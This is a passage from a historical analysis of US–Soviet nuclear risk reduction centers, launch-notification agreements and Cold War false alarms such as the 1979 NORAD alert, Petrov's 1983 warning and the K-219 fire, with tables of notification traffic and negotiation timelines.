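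In February 1984, Nunn introduced a Senate resolution that listed five possible functions for the centers. They could work out procedures in case a third party used nuclear weapons, and keep in close contact during such a threat. They could share information about groups trying to obtain nuclear weapons or materials. They could also explain military activities that the other side might misunderstand in a crisis, and discuss nuclear doctrines and forces.

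Suppose that in 1985 a terrorist group announces that it has hidden a stolen American warhead in Leningrad harbour. Soviet officials need to know whether a warhead is missing, what type it is, and whether their disposal team can move it safely. Neither Reagan nor his ambassador could have answered these questions. A weapons engineer in Washington could have, but only if someone had already decided what he was allowed to tell the Soviet Union about the inside of an American warhead. The working group wanted officials to make such decisions in advance.

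The Soviet Union was wary of the joint planning that American senators were now asking for, although Semenov had asked for joint measures against accidents and third-country attacks in 1970. The Americans had resisted that earlier request.

Other American groups were working on similar ideas. *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center*, a Stanford paper, describes William Perry's suggestion of two jointly staffed stations, one in Washington and one in Moscow. Perry also belonged to the Nunn–Warner group. At Harvard, William Ury and Richard Smoke recommended a "crisis control system" in a report to the government, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Study Group At Law School Drafts Plan To Deter War*.

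### Four objections

The Pentagon's report of April 1983 set out the main objections. The first was that Soviet officials could use a center to spread false information. When tensions were high, they might tell their American colleagues that troops massing near a border were only on exercise, and the Americans might believe them too readily after months of friendly contact.

Blechman and Krepon (1986), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, replied that this risk came with any dealings between the two countries and that professional staff could manage it. Barry Blechman had been a member of the Nunn–Warner group. They were right that Moscow could lie just as easily through its ambassador. Their reply is less convincing about misplaced trust, which is a greater danger between people who work together every day. A notice in a fixed format largely avoids this danger because it contains a definite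 claim that satellites can soon check.

The Pentagon also feared that a center would be a "cumbersome, extra layer" that slowed decisions when speed mattered most. Another worry was that its staff might start settling matters with Moscow before the president had decided what to do. The Senate committee expected that the centers might handle "very sensitive discussions and, even, negotiations", so it wanted the American one under the Secretary of State. Blechman and Krepon proposed that leaders keep using diplomats and the hot line in a crisis, and that the centers pass on technical information and stay out of the substance of any dispute. This proposal answers the objections well, but it gives up most of what "crisis control" had meant.

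The third objection was espionage. A Soviet officer inside an American crisis center could learn what his hosts had and had not detected from the questions they asked him. Blechman and Krepon therefore wanted each country to staff its own center and allow liaison officers from the other's embassy to visit under escort. This would protect secrets, but the Americans would lose the chance to watch their Soviet colleagues receive and handle messages.

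Finally, the Pentagon thought a center would give Moscow a legitimate way to bring up any crisis, including those in which Soviet involvement would raise tensions. If two Central American states went to war, for example, Moscow could ask to discuss the war at the center, and Washington would look evasive if it refused. Under Blechman and Krepon's plan, the foreign and defence ministers would meet once a year to set the centers' agenda. That would have made it harder for either side to add a new dispute during a crisis, though it could not have stopped Moscow from asking.

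Blechman and Krepon also argued for the centers on grounds that did not depend on crises. Neither country had an institution specifically responsible for reducing nuclear risks, they argued, so more urgent business always pushed that work aside. They wanted the centers to start as clearing houses for information that existing agreements required, and later to plan against nuclear terrorism. They hoped that routine work in good years would create a "buffer" to protect that work in bad years.

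### From Geneva to the Rose Garden

Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed at their Geneva summit in November 1985 to have experts explore the idea. The experts met informally in Geneva on 5–6 May and 25 August 1986. The two leaders approved formal negotiations at Reykjavik in October, and these took only three days, 13 January and 3–4 May 1987. According to the Reagan Library (1987), Richard Perle of the Defense Department and Robert Linhard of the White House led the American delegation in May, and Ambassador Alexei Obukhov led the Soviet one. Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the agreement in the White House Rose Garden on 15 September.

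The negotiators considered joint staffing but rejected it because the centers would contain sensitive equipment such as military communications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord*. They also left out the crisis role and the talks on terrorism and doctrine. Hermann, in *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*, called the result "a pale version of the original proposal". Blechman titled his 1988 article about it "A Minimal Reduction of a Major Risk".

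Some American commentators suspected that the administration had shrunk the plan to limit Congress's influence over the negotiations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, cite CIA reports that complicate this explanation. In the exploratory meetings, the American delegation proposed various roles for the centers, including giving notice of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. The Pentagon also still had objections, so neither government had much reason to push for the larger plan. The resulting plan was close to the first phase that Blechman and Krepon had recommended, without a commitment to a second.

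### What the agreement set up

The agreement has seven short articles. Each government must establish a center in its capital and staff it as it sees fit, and representatives of the two sides must meet at least once a year. The agreement took effect when it was signed. It has no end date, but either government may withdraw with twelve months' written notice.

Protocol I, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet*, lists what the centers must send. The list originally included only notices of missile launches under the 1971 agreement or the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The two governments can add to it whenever they conclude a new agreement. Each may also send other messages "as a display of good will", and everything sent is confidential unless they agree otherwise.

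The list of required notifications covers only planned events, not nuclear accidents. If an American bomber had crashed with a weapon on board in 1989, Washington could have reported it through the center as a goodwill message, but the 1971 agreement still called for using the hot line for anything urgent.

The link, described in Protocol II, used two satellite circuits, one through the Intelsat system and one through the Soviet Statsionar system. Each circuit carried 4,800 bits per second, enough to fax a typical page in about a minute. Operators could also coordinate a transmission by typing short messages on a separate keyboard link, called an orderwire. A device encrypted each message by mixing it with random data from a floppy disk, and the two governments exchanged the keys through their embassies. Moscow sent its messages in Russian and Washington in English. The United States provided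 the shared equipment, and the Soviet Union paid for its half.

The centers used nearly the same technology as the hot line but had different users. Leaders decide case by case whether to use the hot line and what to say on it, while the centers connect two government offices whose staff send standard notices without asking their leaders each time. The State Department states that the centers do not replace the hot line or ordinary diplomacy and have no role in managing crises.

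The American center is in the State Department, where diplomats and civil servants staff it day and night. The Soviet center was in the Ministry of Defence, where the Russian center remains. Notices sent to Moscow therefore arrive in the ministry that runs the warning radars, while the State Department has to pass on to the Pentagon those sent to Washington.

### One missile launch, from notice to impact

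The two governments signed a broader agreement on launch notices in Moscow on 31 May 1988, two months after the centers opened. Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009) prints the text and explains the gaps it filled. The 1971 agreement required notice only of launches beyond national territory towards the other country. Under the 1972 agreement, the two governments warned ships and aircraft of a danger area but did not have to disclose that a missile was the cause. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have required notice of more launches, but it never came into force. In 1982 Reagan proposed notice of all long-range launches. Negotiators of a new strategic arms treaty had already drafted much of the procedure when Washington suggested a separate agreement in May 1988.

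The agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of "any launch" of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice must give the planned date, the launch area and the impact area.

If the Soviet rocket forces planned to fire a missile on 10 October 1989 from Plesetsk, in northern Russia, to the Kamchatka peninsula, an officer at the Moscow center would fill in the agreed form on 8 October. He would define the impact area by the coordinates of its corners, or by the coordinates of a circle's center and its radius. He could make the area as large as he liked, and he would not have to give the launch hour, missile type or payload.

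He then uses the orderwire to tell the American operator that a message is coming. She confirms that her machine is ready, and about a minute later the page prints in Washington in Russian. According to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012), the center's officers translate incoming notices into English and distribute them to the relevant agencies. The two governments have agreed in advance on what such a notice says, so nobody has to wake the Secretary of State. The English text goes to the Pentagon and the officers who watch for missile launches.

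On 10 October a technical fault delays the launch. A notice is valid for four days, counting from the planned date, so the Soviet side can launch on any day up to 13 October without sending another notice. On 12 October an American satellite detects the heat of a rocket at Plesetsk. The officers on duty have the notice and see a single missile on course for Kamchatka, so they log it as the expected test. The notice would not have reassured them if the missile had headed over the pole towards North America, or if twenty more had followed it.

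Advance notice of a missile test is useful when a single launch might otherwise puzzle the other side for several minutes, which is a much more common case than a surprise attack. A government planning a surprise attack could announce a test as cover for its first missile, but it would gain very little, because an attack on a thousand American missile silos would need hundreds of missiles, and satellites would detect them all.

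For missiles fired from submarines, the notice has to name only a sea or bay, or one quarter of an ocean. This is enough to explain a launch detected by satellite, but too vague to help anyone hunt the submarine.

### Where the messages came from

Shultz and Shevardnadze exchanged the first message at a ceremony on 22 March 1988, and formal operations began on 1 April. The Americans sent their first treaty notice five days later. The first Soviet notice did not reach the new office in Washington until 2 June, two months after operations began. The original duties were too narrow to keep the staff busy.

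The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated a class of land-based missiles and let each side's inspectors confirm it. Both sides had to send constant notices about the inspections and the missiles themselves. By the end of 1988 the centers had exchanged 1,800 messages, almost all about this treaty, so launch notices were a small part of the traffic from the beginning.

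The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 brought another large increase in notices. It also made launch notices more detailed by requiring each side to state the radio frequencies on which a test missile would broadcast its flight data. Under a 1989 agreement, the two sides also had to announce a major exercise with heavy bombers at least fourteen days ahead. By its tenth anniversary in 1998, the American center had sent and received 15,000 notices under nearly twenty agreements.

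New START, the 2010 treaty that limited strategic weapons, generated more than 25,000 notices before Russia suspended it in 2023. They covered activities such as missile launches, bomber flights, inspections, and the production and destruction of weapons. This table comes from figures that the center's director, Jody Daniel, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov. Its last column combines the figures for two European agreements: the treaty that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, and the Vienna Document, under which states share information about their armed forces and exercises.

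| Year | New START notices from Russia | New START notices to Russia | New START total | Notices under the two European agreements, all countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 | 2,207 | 2,834 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 | 2,420 | 2,942 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 | 2,368 | 2,942 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 | 2,120 | 2,081 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 | 1,704 | 2,201 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 | 2,073 | 2,496 |

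New START alone therefore produced an average of five or six notices a day. Traffic under the treaty rose in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. This gives some support to Blechman and Krepon's idea of a buffer, although the treaty still required both governments to send the notices.

It is hard to tell from the number of messages how much safer they made anyone. A notice that a bomber has gone to a repair plant probably prevents nothing by itself. Zhukov and Gottemoeller, who was the chief American negotiator of New START, argue that the centers have reduced the risk of misunderstanding, but they concede that there is little public evidence of cause and effect. Their better argument is that the centers make communication a habit. The staff test the line every two hours by contacting a person at the other end, so they would soon notice a fault. They also know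 the forms, and each side can be confident that a message comes from the other government.

### Uses nobody had planned

The agreement let the two governments add to the list and send goodwill messages, so the centers could take on work that its drafters had not foreseen. In November 1991 the American center joined a communications network for European security, which accounts for the last column of the table. It later handled notices about chemical weapons, and in 2013 it began exchanging notices with Russia about cyber incidents. In late 2020 the United States used a similar European arrangement to report the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers broke into American government networks through commercial software. In 2021 the American center became the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center.

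The best-known goodwill message dates from 11 September 2001. After the attacks on New York and Washington, American forces went to DEFCON 3, and officials wanted Moscow to know why. The military link in the Pentagon was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a message through the center. It gave the alert level and said that the step was "not directed at Russia". (The State Department's history of the center mistakenly describes this as the highest alert level.)

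In October 1973 American forces had gone to the same alert level without any such message, but the comparison somewhat overstates the center's value. The 1973 alert was a warning to Moscow, so Washington did not want to explain it away. In 2001 the two governments were on good terms, and people around the world could see the reason for the alert on television. President Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush, and Moscow would probably have stayed calm without the message. But the center did give Armitage a working line and someone to answer it on a day when the usual military link had failed.

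On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Although the 1988 agreement does not cover missiles of that range, the Kremlin said it had notified Washington through the center thirty minutes before the launch. The Pentagon confirmed receiving a brief warning. The notice did not help the people of Dnipro, but the Americans knew from it that the missile was not the start of a nuclear attack.

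### What still flows

Russia suspended New START in February 2023. The United States kept sending its own notices for a few months, hoping Russia would resume, then on 1 June stopped sending information on the status and location of its weapons. On 3 June Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the two countries would no longer exchange notices under New START but would continue launch notices under the 1988 agreement, according to TASS.

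ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023) reports that in March he had declined to say whether the 1988 agreement would cover every test that New START had covered. On paper there should be no gap for long-range ballistic missiles, since the agreement applies to any launch of one. The larger loss is information about missiles between launches. Before 2023 Russia would have notified Washington when it moved a missile from its base to a repair plant. Washington now has to learn of such moves from satellites and other intelligence, and may misread what it sees.

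New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally, but the United States had not responded. The expiry did not affect the centers or the launch agreement, which rest on separate texts with no end date.

On 4 March, a month after New START ended, the United States test-launched an unarmed Minuteman III missile from California. When the Russian news agency Sputnik asked Ryabkov whether Washington had given notice, he replied that the 1988 agreement "is working", according to B92's *Moscow admits* (2026). He did not explicitly confirm a notice for that launch, but his answer strongly implies there was one. Two older treaties on underground nuclear explosions, under which each side sent eight notices a year up to 2022, also remained in force after New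 START ended, though Ryabkov mentioned only launches in his statements.

In August 2026 the United States and forty other countries called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and space rockets. Sputnik's *美国及另外40国呼吁对发射弹道导弹进行提前通报* (2026) reports that the notices should include the class of missile and the direction of launch, neither of which the 1988 agreement requires. According to Perry World House (2026), the call was probably aimed mainly at China, which had tested a missile in the Pacific in July.

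Russia's Foreign Ministry rejected the call on 22 August, saying that Russia did not consider itself one of the countries addressed, according to Vedomosti's *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). Russia already has agreements to exchange launch notices with the United States and China, and could reasonably argue that the call was meant for governments that do not. The rejection therefore need not mean that Moscow is turning away from such notices.

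## What the agreements did during false alarms and accidents

The centers' routine notices concern planned events, but the accidents and false alarms covered by the 1971 agreement come without warning and may be over in minutes.

### Six coded messages

On 30 September 1976, exactly five years after the 1971 agreement, the two governments signed a protocol on how to word urgent notices, which the agreement had left unsettled. The protocol appears to have stayed secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013, according to *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) from the National Security Archive, a private institute in Washington that obtains and publishes government records. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) reproduces the protocol and explains how the Americans would use it.

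Each message consists of the word ATOM and a three-digit number, and both sides hold the full text that the number stands for. The first three cover the events in Articles 2 and 3: ATOM 111 is for a possible detonation, ATOM 222 for unidentified objects on warning systems, and ATOM 333 for interference. ATOM 444 is for a failed launch in which an unarmed missile has strayed, or may stray, beyond national territory. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, a government can send ATOM 555 to ask the other side for an explanation, or ATOM 666 if it fears its own actions will be misread.

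The protocol also added a duty to reply. A government that receives ATOM 222, 333 or 555 must urgently send whatever appropriate information it has.

The Pentagon estimated that a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. Translating an incoming message usually took about ten minutes. The codes saved drafting and translation time, but someone still had to reach the president, directly or through one of three senior officials, before the operators could send anything. For incoming messages, a White House call list named the people to telephone if either government reported an accidental launch or detonation.

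### The American alarms of 1979

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A radar on the West Coast had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it, with high confidence, as a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom described the "very chilling experience" of wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and Secretary of Defense Harold Brown, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track.

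Of the American false alarms in these years, this one fits Article 3 best, because a warning radar really had detected an unidentified object. But sending ATOM 222 would have taken about as long as the supposed missile needed to land. Once the officers knew there was no missile, they had no risk of war to report.

The better-known alarm came on 9 November. Software that simulated a mass missile attack got into the live displays at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which passed the warning on to other command posts. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money. Brown's report to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*, describes what followed. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that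 something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none. In less than six minutes, a conference of duty officers judged the warning false. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him.

Popular accounts make the episode more dramatic. According to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), American bombers and missiles went on full alert, and Brzezinski, woken at 3 a.m., was one minute away from advising Carter to retaliate. But Brown told Carter that no American nuclear force had raised its alert level. The story of the telephone call comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had worked for Brzezinski, and Burr accepted it in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*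 (2012). Odom's notes, published in 2020, cast doubt on it. Brzezinski may have confused this alarm with another, possibly that of 3 June 1980, which began before 3 a.m. Odom listened to the conference call during the June alarm and found it "eerie", according to the National Security Archive.

Article 3 did not clearly cover the November alarm, since no sensor had detected anything. ATOM 666 would have fitted better, because Soviet observers could have misread the sudden take-off of fighters and a presidential command aircraft. Washington apparently sent no notice during or after the alarm. On 13 November Ambassador Dobrynin brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance a message from Brezhnev to Carter, which cited only "reports" of the incident. The text, which Vance (1979) passed on that day, does not mention the 1971 agreement. Brezhnev wrote that errors of this kind must be excluded "not 99,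 but all 100 per cent". He was also alarmed by reports that nobody had told the president, since this meant that the world could come to the brink without the president's knowledge.

American officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev's concern was sincere. NATO was due to decide in December whether to deploy new American missiles in Europe, and Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) warned the allies that Moscow might use the false alarm to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, took the concern more seriously. In a State Department memorandum (1979), he wrote that false alerts were not rare and that Washington would worry too if a similar alert had sent a dozen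 Soviet aircraft into the air. He also noted that the alert procedure did not include telling the Secretary of State about an all-out attack, although Vance was one of the three officials through whom hot line messages could be approved.

Shulman lost the argument over the reply. On 4 December a State Department official handed the Soviet embassy a statement that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Moscow answered two weeks later that it had raised the matter out of "profound and natural concern". A short factual notice on 9 November would have avoided much of this exchange. But Washington would have had to admit an embarrassing fault a month before the NATO decision, and the agreement's risk test gave it grounds for staying silent.

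### A faulty chip and four real missiles

At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down. The display then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched ones.

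Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the false alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee, reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that every command post had rejected the data within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the displays contradicted one another. An airborne command post in the Pacific nevertheless took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because takeoff was the next step in the procedure.

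The fault was in a 46-cent circuit. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The circuit was randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 6 June NORAD reproduced the error while looking for its source, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the test message and installed a display that let its staff see what they were sending.

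Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert, raise their own, and start a chain reaction. According to Burr, an unnamed official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. ATOM 666 was designed for this danger, but there is no sign that anyone sent it. Gromyko raised the alarms with the American ambassador in Moscow, and on 16 June Dobrynin asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about them. Muskie told him that human judgment had prevented any danger of war. Once again, the two governments talked through diplomats after the event, at the Soviet side's request.

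The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident than Muskie was. According to Burr's summary, Sagan thinks officials blamed cheap components and individual mistakes for failures caused by the design of the whole system. Sagan also argues that a false alarm could have ended worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

Less than three months earlier, in mid-March 1980, the Soviet Union had launched four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's projected path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so NORAD and the Pentagon convened an emergency conference. If the circuit had failed during this launch, the satellites would have detected real missiles, and the officers would have lost their best reason for rejecting the false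 warnings.

Advance notice from Moscow of the March launch would have been useful. The 1971 agreement did not clearly require notice of a launch from the sea, but the 1988 agreement does. In 1979–80 the Americans held four conferences at the second-highest level of alarm, one of them because of the March launch. They never convened a conference at the highest level, which would have brought in the president.

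The Senate investigation's figures also help explain why Article 3 requires notice only when there is a risk of war. In 1979 American officers held 78 lower-level conferences about detections that might have been a threat to North America. If each had required a notice, Washington would have sent Moscow three every two weeks, nearly all about natural phenomena or harmless objects, and Soviet officers would soon have stopped paying attention.

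### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down the Korean airliner, Soviet warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellites' control post south of Moscow, told his superiors the alarm was false. He later said he didn't trust the new system and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radars never confirmed the launches, and investigators blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds.

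Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, though he is often called the man who saved the world. Had he reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him, check the radar data, and persuade the leadership to fire. His good judgment kept that process from starting, which was valuable in a year when his superiors already feared an attack. Most of what is known about the incident comes from interviews that he and his commander, General Yuri Votintsev, gave years later.

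Article 3 arguably covered Petrov's false alarm, but no Soviet notice is known, and the public learned of the alarm only in the 1990s. If Moscow had sent ATOM 222, the protocol would have obliged Washington to share what it knew, which was that it had launched nothing. Soviet leaders would have received the same reply if the attack had been real. The report of only five missiles and the lack of radar confirmation were better evidence because the Americans could not control how a Soviet officer interpreted them.

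### Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. According to Bunk's *The Year The World Almost Blew Up*, the Soviet leadership "nearly ordered" a pre-emptive strike on 9 November and readied its whole nuclear arsenal.

An American intelligence estimate of 1984 on the previous year's war scare listed extra reconnaissance flights and higher readiness for air units in East Germany and Poland, but concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews the work of the intelligence agencies for the White House, disagreed. It reported that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", as quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new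 light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Taylor Downing, who wrote a book about the war scare, told The Nation in *Standing on the Brink* that the report proved him right. But according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, the board interviewed American and British officials, who could know only indirectly what Soviet leaders believed.

Soviet records are better evidence. The National Security Archive (2018) published a 1981 speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main task was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. It also published warnings about NATO's autumn exercises sent to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling body. The Archive concludes that senior Soviet figures feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees". The historian Simon Miles, however, argues that there was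 no real war scare. It seems well established that some officials feared an attack, but this does not show that they came close to ordering one.

The exercise created a danger of inadvertent war, but the 1971 agreement did not apply because an exercise is not an accident or an unexplained incident. Article IV of the 1973 agreement entitled Soviet leaders to urgent consultations if they believed that nuclear war was close, but they are not known to have asked for any. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, had used a less formal channel in June, when he warned Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that the two countries might reach war through "miscalculation". The National Security Archive (2013) published Harriman's notes of the conversation.

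Advance notice of a NATO exercise in 1983 might not have helped much. In *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter*, Brezhnev had complained about large American exercises "in simulation of nuclear war", even though he knew about them in advance. In 1983 the Soviets feared that NATO would use an exercise as cover for an attack, and an announcement would have been consistent with that fear. To reassure them, it would have needed details that Soviet intelligence could check, such as a promise that no bombers would leave their bases. Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out that the two governments also had different worries in these years. Americans who called for measures to reduce risk were concerned about misread actions and third parties, while the Soviet leadership feared the United States itself.

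### The fire on K-219

The best example of prompt notice followed an accident at sea on 3 October 1986, when leaking fuel exploded in a missile tube of the Soviet submarine K-219, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Bermuda. The submarine carried about thirty nuclear warheads. Three men died in the explosion and fire, and a fourth, Sergei Preminin, died after shutting down the reactors by hand.

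Mikhail Gorbachev informed Ronald Reagan the next day. The National Security Archive (2016) dates the notice to 3 October, but Reagan (1986) recorded a call about the fire in his *Diary Entry* for the 4th, commenting, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect". Gorbachev's message arrived two hours before the news agency TASS announced the accident, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. He assured Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental launch or radioactive contamination. Reagan offered help, but Moscow did not accept it. A White House spokesman said that the Soviets had informed Washington "very promptly", according to Stars and Stripes' *Soviets report 3 killed in fire on nuclear sub* (1986). Secretary of State George Shultz called notice after 24 hours "pretty good", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Stricken Soviet Sub Dead in Water* (1986).

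The agreement requires immediate notice, so a day is a long delay. Whether Article 2 applied depends on whether an exploding missile fuel tank next to nuclear warheads involves "a possible detonation". Gorbachev's message ruled out a nuclear explosion, which implied that Article 2 did not apply. If so, he was using the option in Article 5 to inform the other side. None of these accounts mentions the agreement or the hot line. The Soviet government had disgraced itself in April by concealing the Chernobyl reactor accident for days, and Gorbachev was due to meet Reagan in Iceland a week later. These reasons are enough to explain his openness, although the agreement may have made the message seem more normal.

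The reassurance was also more confident than the facts allowed. In *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU*, the transcript of a Soviet Politburo meeting on 6 October, the head of the navy, Admiral Vladimir Chernavin, says that a team had felt the hull by hand to find out whether it was hot. Gorbachev asked whether they had sensors for that, and Chernavin said no. The submarine had already sunk by then, and the members were still asking whether water pressure could set off a warhead. Chernavin said that the navy's experts had ruled this out. Gorbachev then proposed informing the Americans again, along with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

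The notice probably helped. American forces would have found a smoking missile submarine on the surface anyway, but without the notice they would have had to guess why Soviet ships were gathering around it. *Kremlin Files Shed New Light On Sub Disaster* (Bernews, 2019) reports that the Kremlin secretly suspected American sabotage. Exchanging messages gave both leaders a reason to treat the sinking as an accident while their governments investigated. But if the explosion had looked like a launch to an American satellite, officers in Colorado would have had to deal with it a day before Gorbachev's message came.

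### The notice that did not arrive

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw an object that resembled a submarine-launched missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch, and by then Russian officers could see that it was not heading for Russia.

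Norway had announced the launch to Russia and other governments weeks earlier, but the Russian authorities had not passed the notice on to the radar crews. The claim in some accounts that Yeltsin was within minutes of ordering a nuclear strike is doubtful. A single missile was a poor reason to start a nuclear war, and Yeltsin had his own reasons to show the public that he was in command.

The US–Soviet agreements did not require this notice. Norway was not a party to any of them, and the 1988 agreement does not cover research rockets. American scientists were taking part, so the United States could have sent a goodwill message through the centers. It would have gone straight to the Russian defence ministry, which ran the radars, but an officer there would still have had to telephone the crews.

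### What the absence of war can show

In the American alarms and in Petrov's, the officers who received the warning also found the error, by comparing one set of instruments with another. In the five or ten minutes available, a message from the other government would have come too late or proved nothing, yet the coded messages of 1976 were designed largely for that period. Messages were more useful before an event, as with the Soviet missiles of March 1980, or afterwards, when one side had to explain why its aircraft had taken off.

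None of these incidents led to war, but that is very weak evidence that the agreements worked, because peace was likely with or without them. The two countries had also avoided nuclear war before 1971. Suppose that the risk of one was 1 per cent a year without the agreements and that they cut it by half. The chance of getting through the twenty years from 1971 to 1991 without a nuclear war would be about 82 per cent without the agreements and 90 per cent with them. These percentages are invented, but the result is similar for any small risk.

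Smaller and more frequent events would provide more useful evidence. The hot line logs in both capitals would show whether anyone ever sent an ATOM message. The receiving side's records might show that an officer lowered an alert because of a notice. Researchers could also compare how American warning crews handled missile tests that Moscow had announced with how they handled similar unannounced tests. If the announced tests led to fewer emergency conferences, the notices were working, even if other factors also helped prevent war.

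Governments could also test the channel directly. One side would send a practice notice at an unannounced hour, and the other would record how many minutes passed before its radar crew on duty read it. One such test in 1994 might have shown that notices sent to Moscow were not reaching the radar crews.

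## Why mishaps were easier to agree on than weapons

The two governments argued for years about how many missiles each could have, and during the same years they signed agreements about missiles that went astray. The usual explanation is that an accident threatens both sides at once. A government that fears its opponent wants to be the stronger of the two, and both cannot have that wish. A government that fears a faulty circuit wants fewer faulty circuits everywhere, including in its opponent's command posts. Fear of mishaps should therefore be easier to act on than fear of each other. The argument has five premises:

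1. Neither side gained from an accident.
2. Measures against accidents left the military balance alone.
3. Each side could see the other break the rules, or had little reason to expect that it would.
4. Officers and officials could run the measures out of public view.
5. The agreements did not need the approval of the US Senate.

The founders of the field treated accidents as part of arms control. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 definition of arms control, which Vaynman still uses in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), covers any military cooperation between potential enemies that reduces "the likelihood of war, its scope and violence if it occurs", or the cost of preparing for it. By that definition, a hot line and a ban on missiles are both arms control, so it makes sense to ask which was easier to agree on.

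### What "easier" could mean

An agreement might count as easier if the two sides reach it sooner, if it requires less of them, or if it survives worsening relations. The table compares the accident agreements with two attempts to limit weapons, the SALT agreements of 1972 and the INF Treaty.

| Agreement | First proposed | Signed | Negotiations | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hot line | December 1962, as a separate measure | June 1963 | A few months | In force |
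| Accidents Measures Agreement | April 1970 | September 1971 | Alongside SALT | In force |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | March or April 1968 | May 1972 | Two rounds of nine days | In force |
| Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement | April 1972 | June 1973 | Fourteen months of private exchanges | In force |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 1982, by US senators | September 1987 | Three days of informal talks and three of formal ones | In force |
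| SALT agreements | 1967 | May 1972 | Seven sessions in two and a half years | Interim agreement expired in 1977; the United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | Two years, a break of more than a year, then almost three more years | Ended in 2019 |

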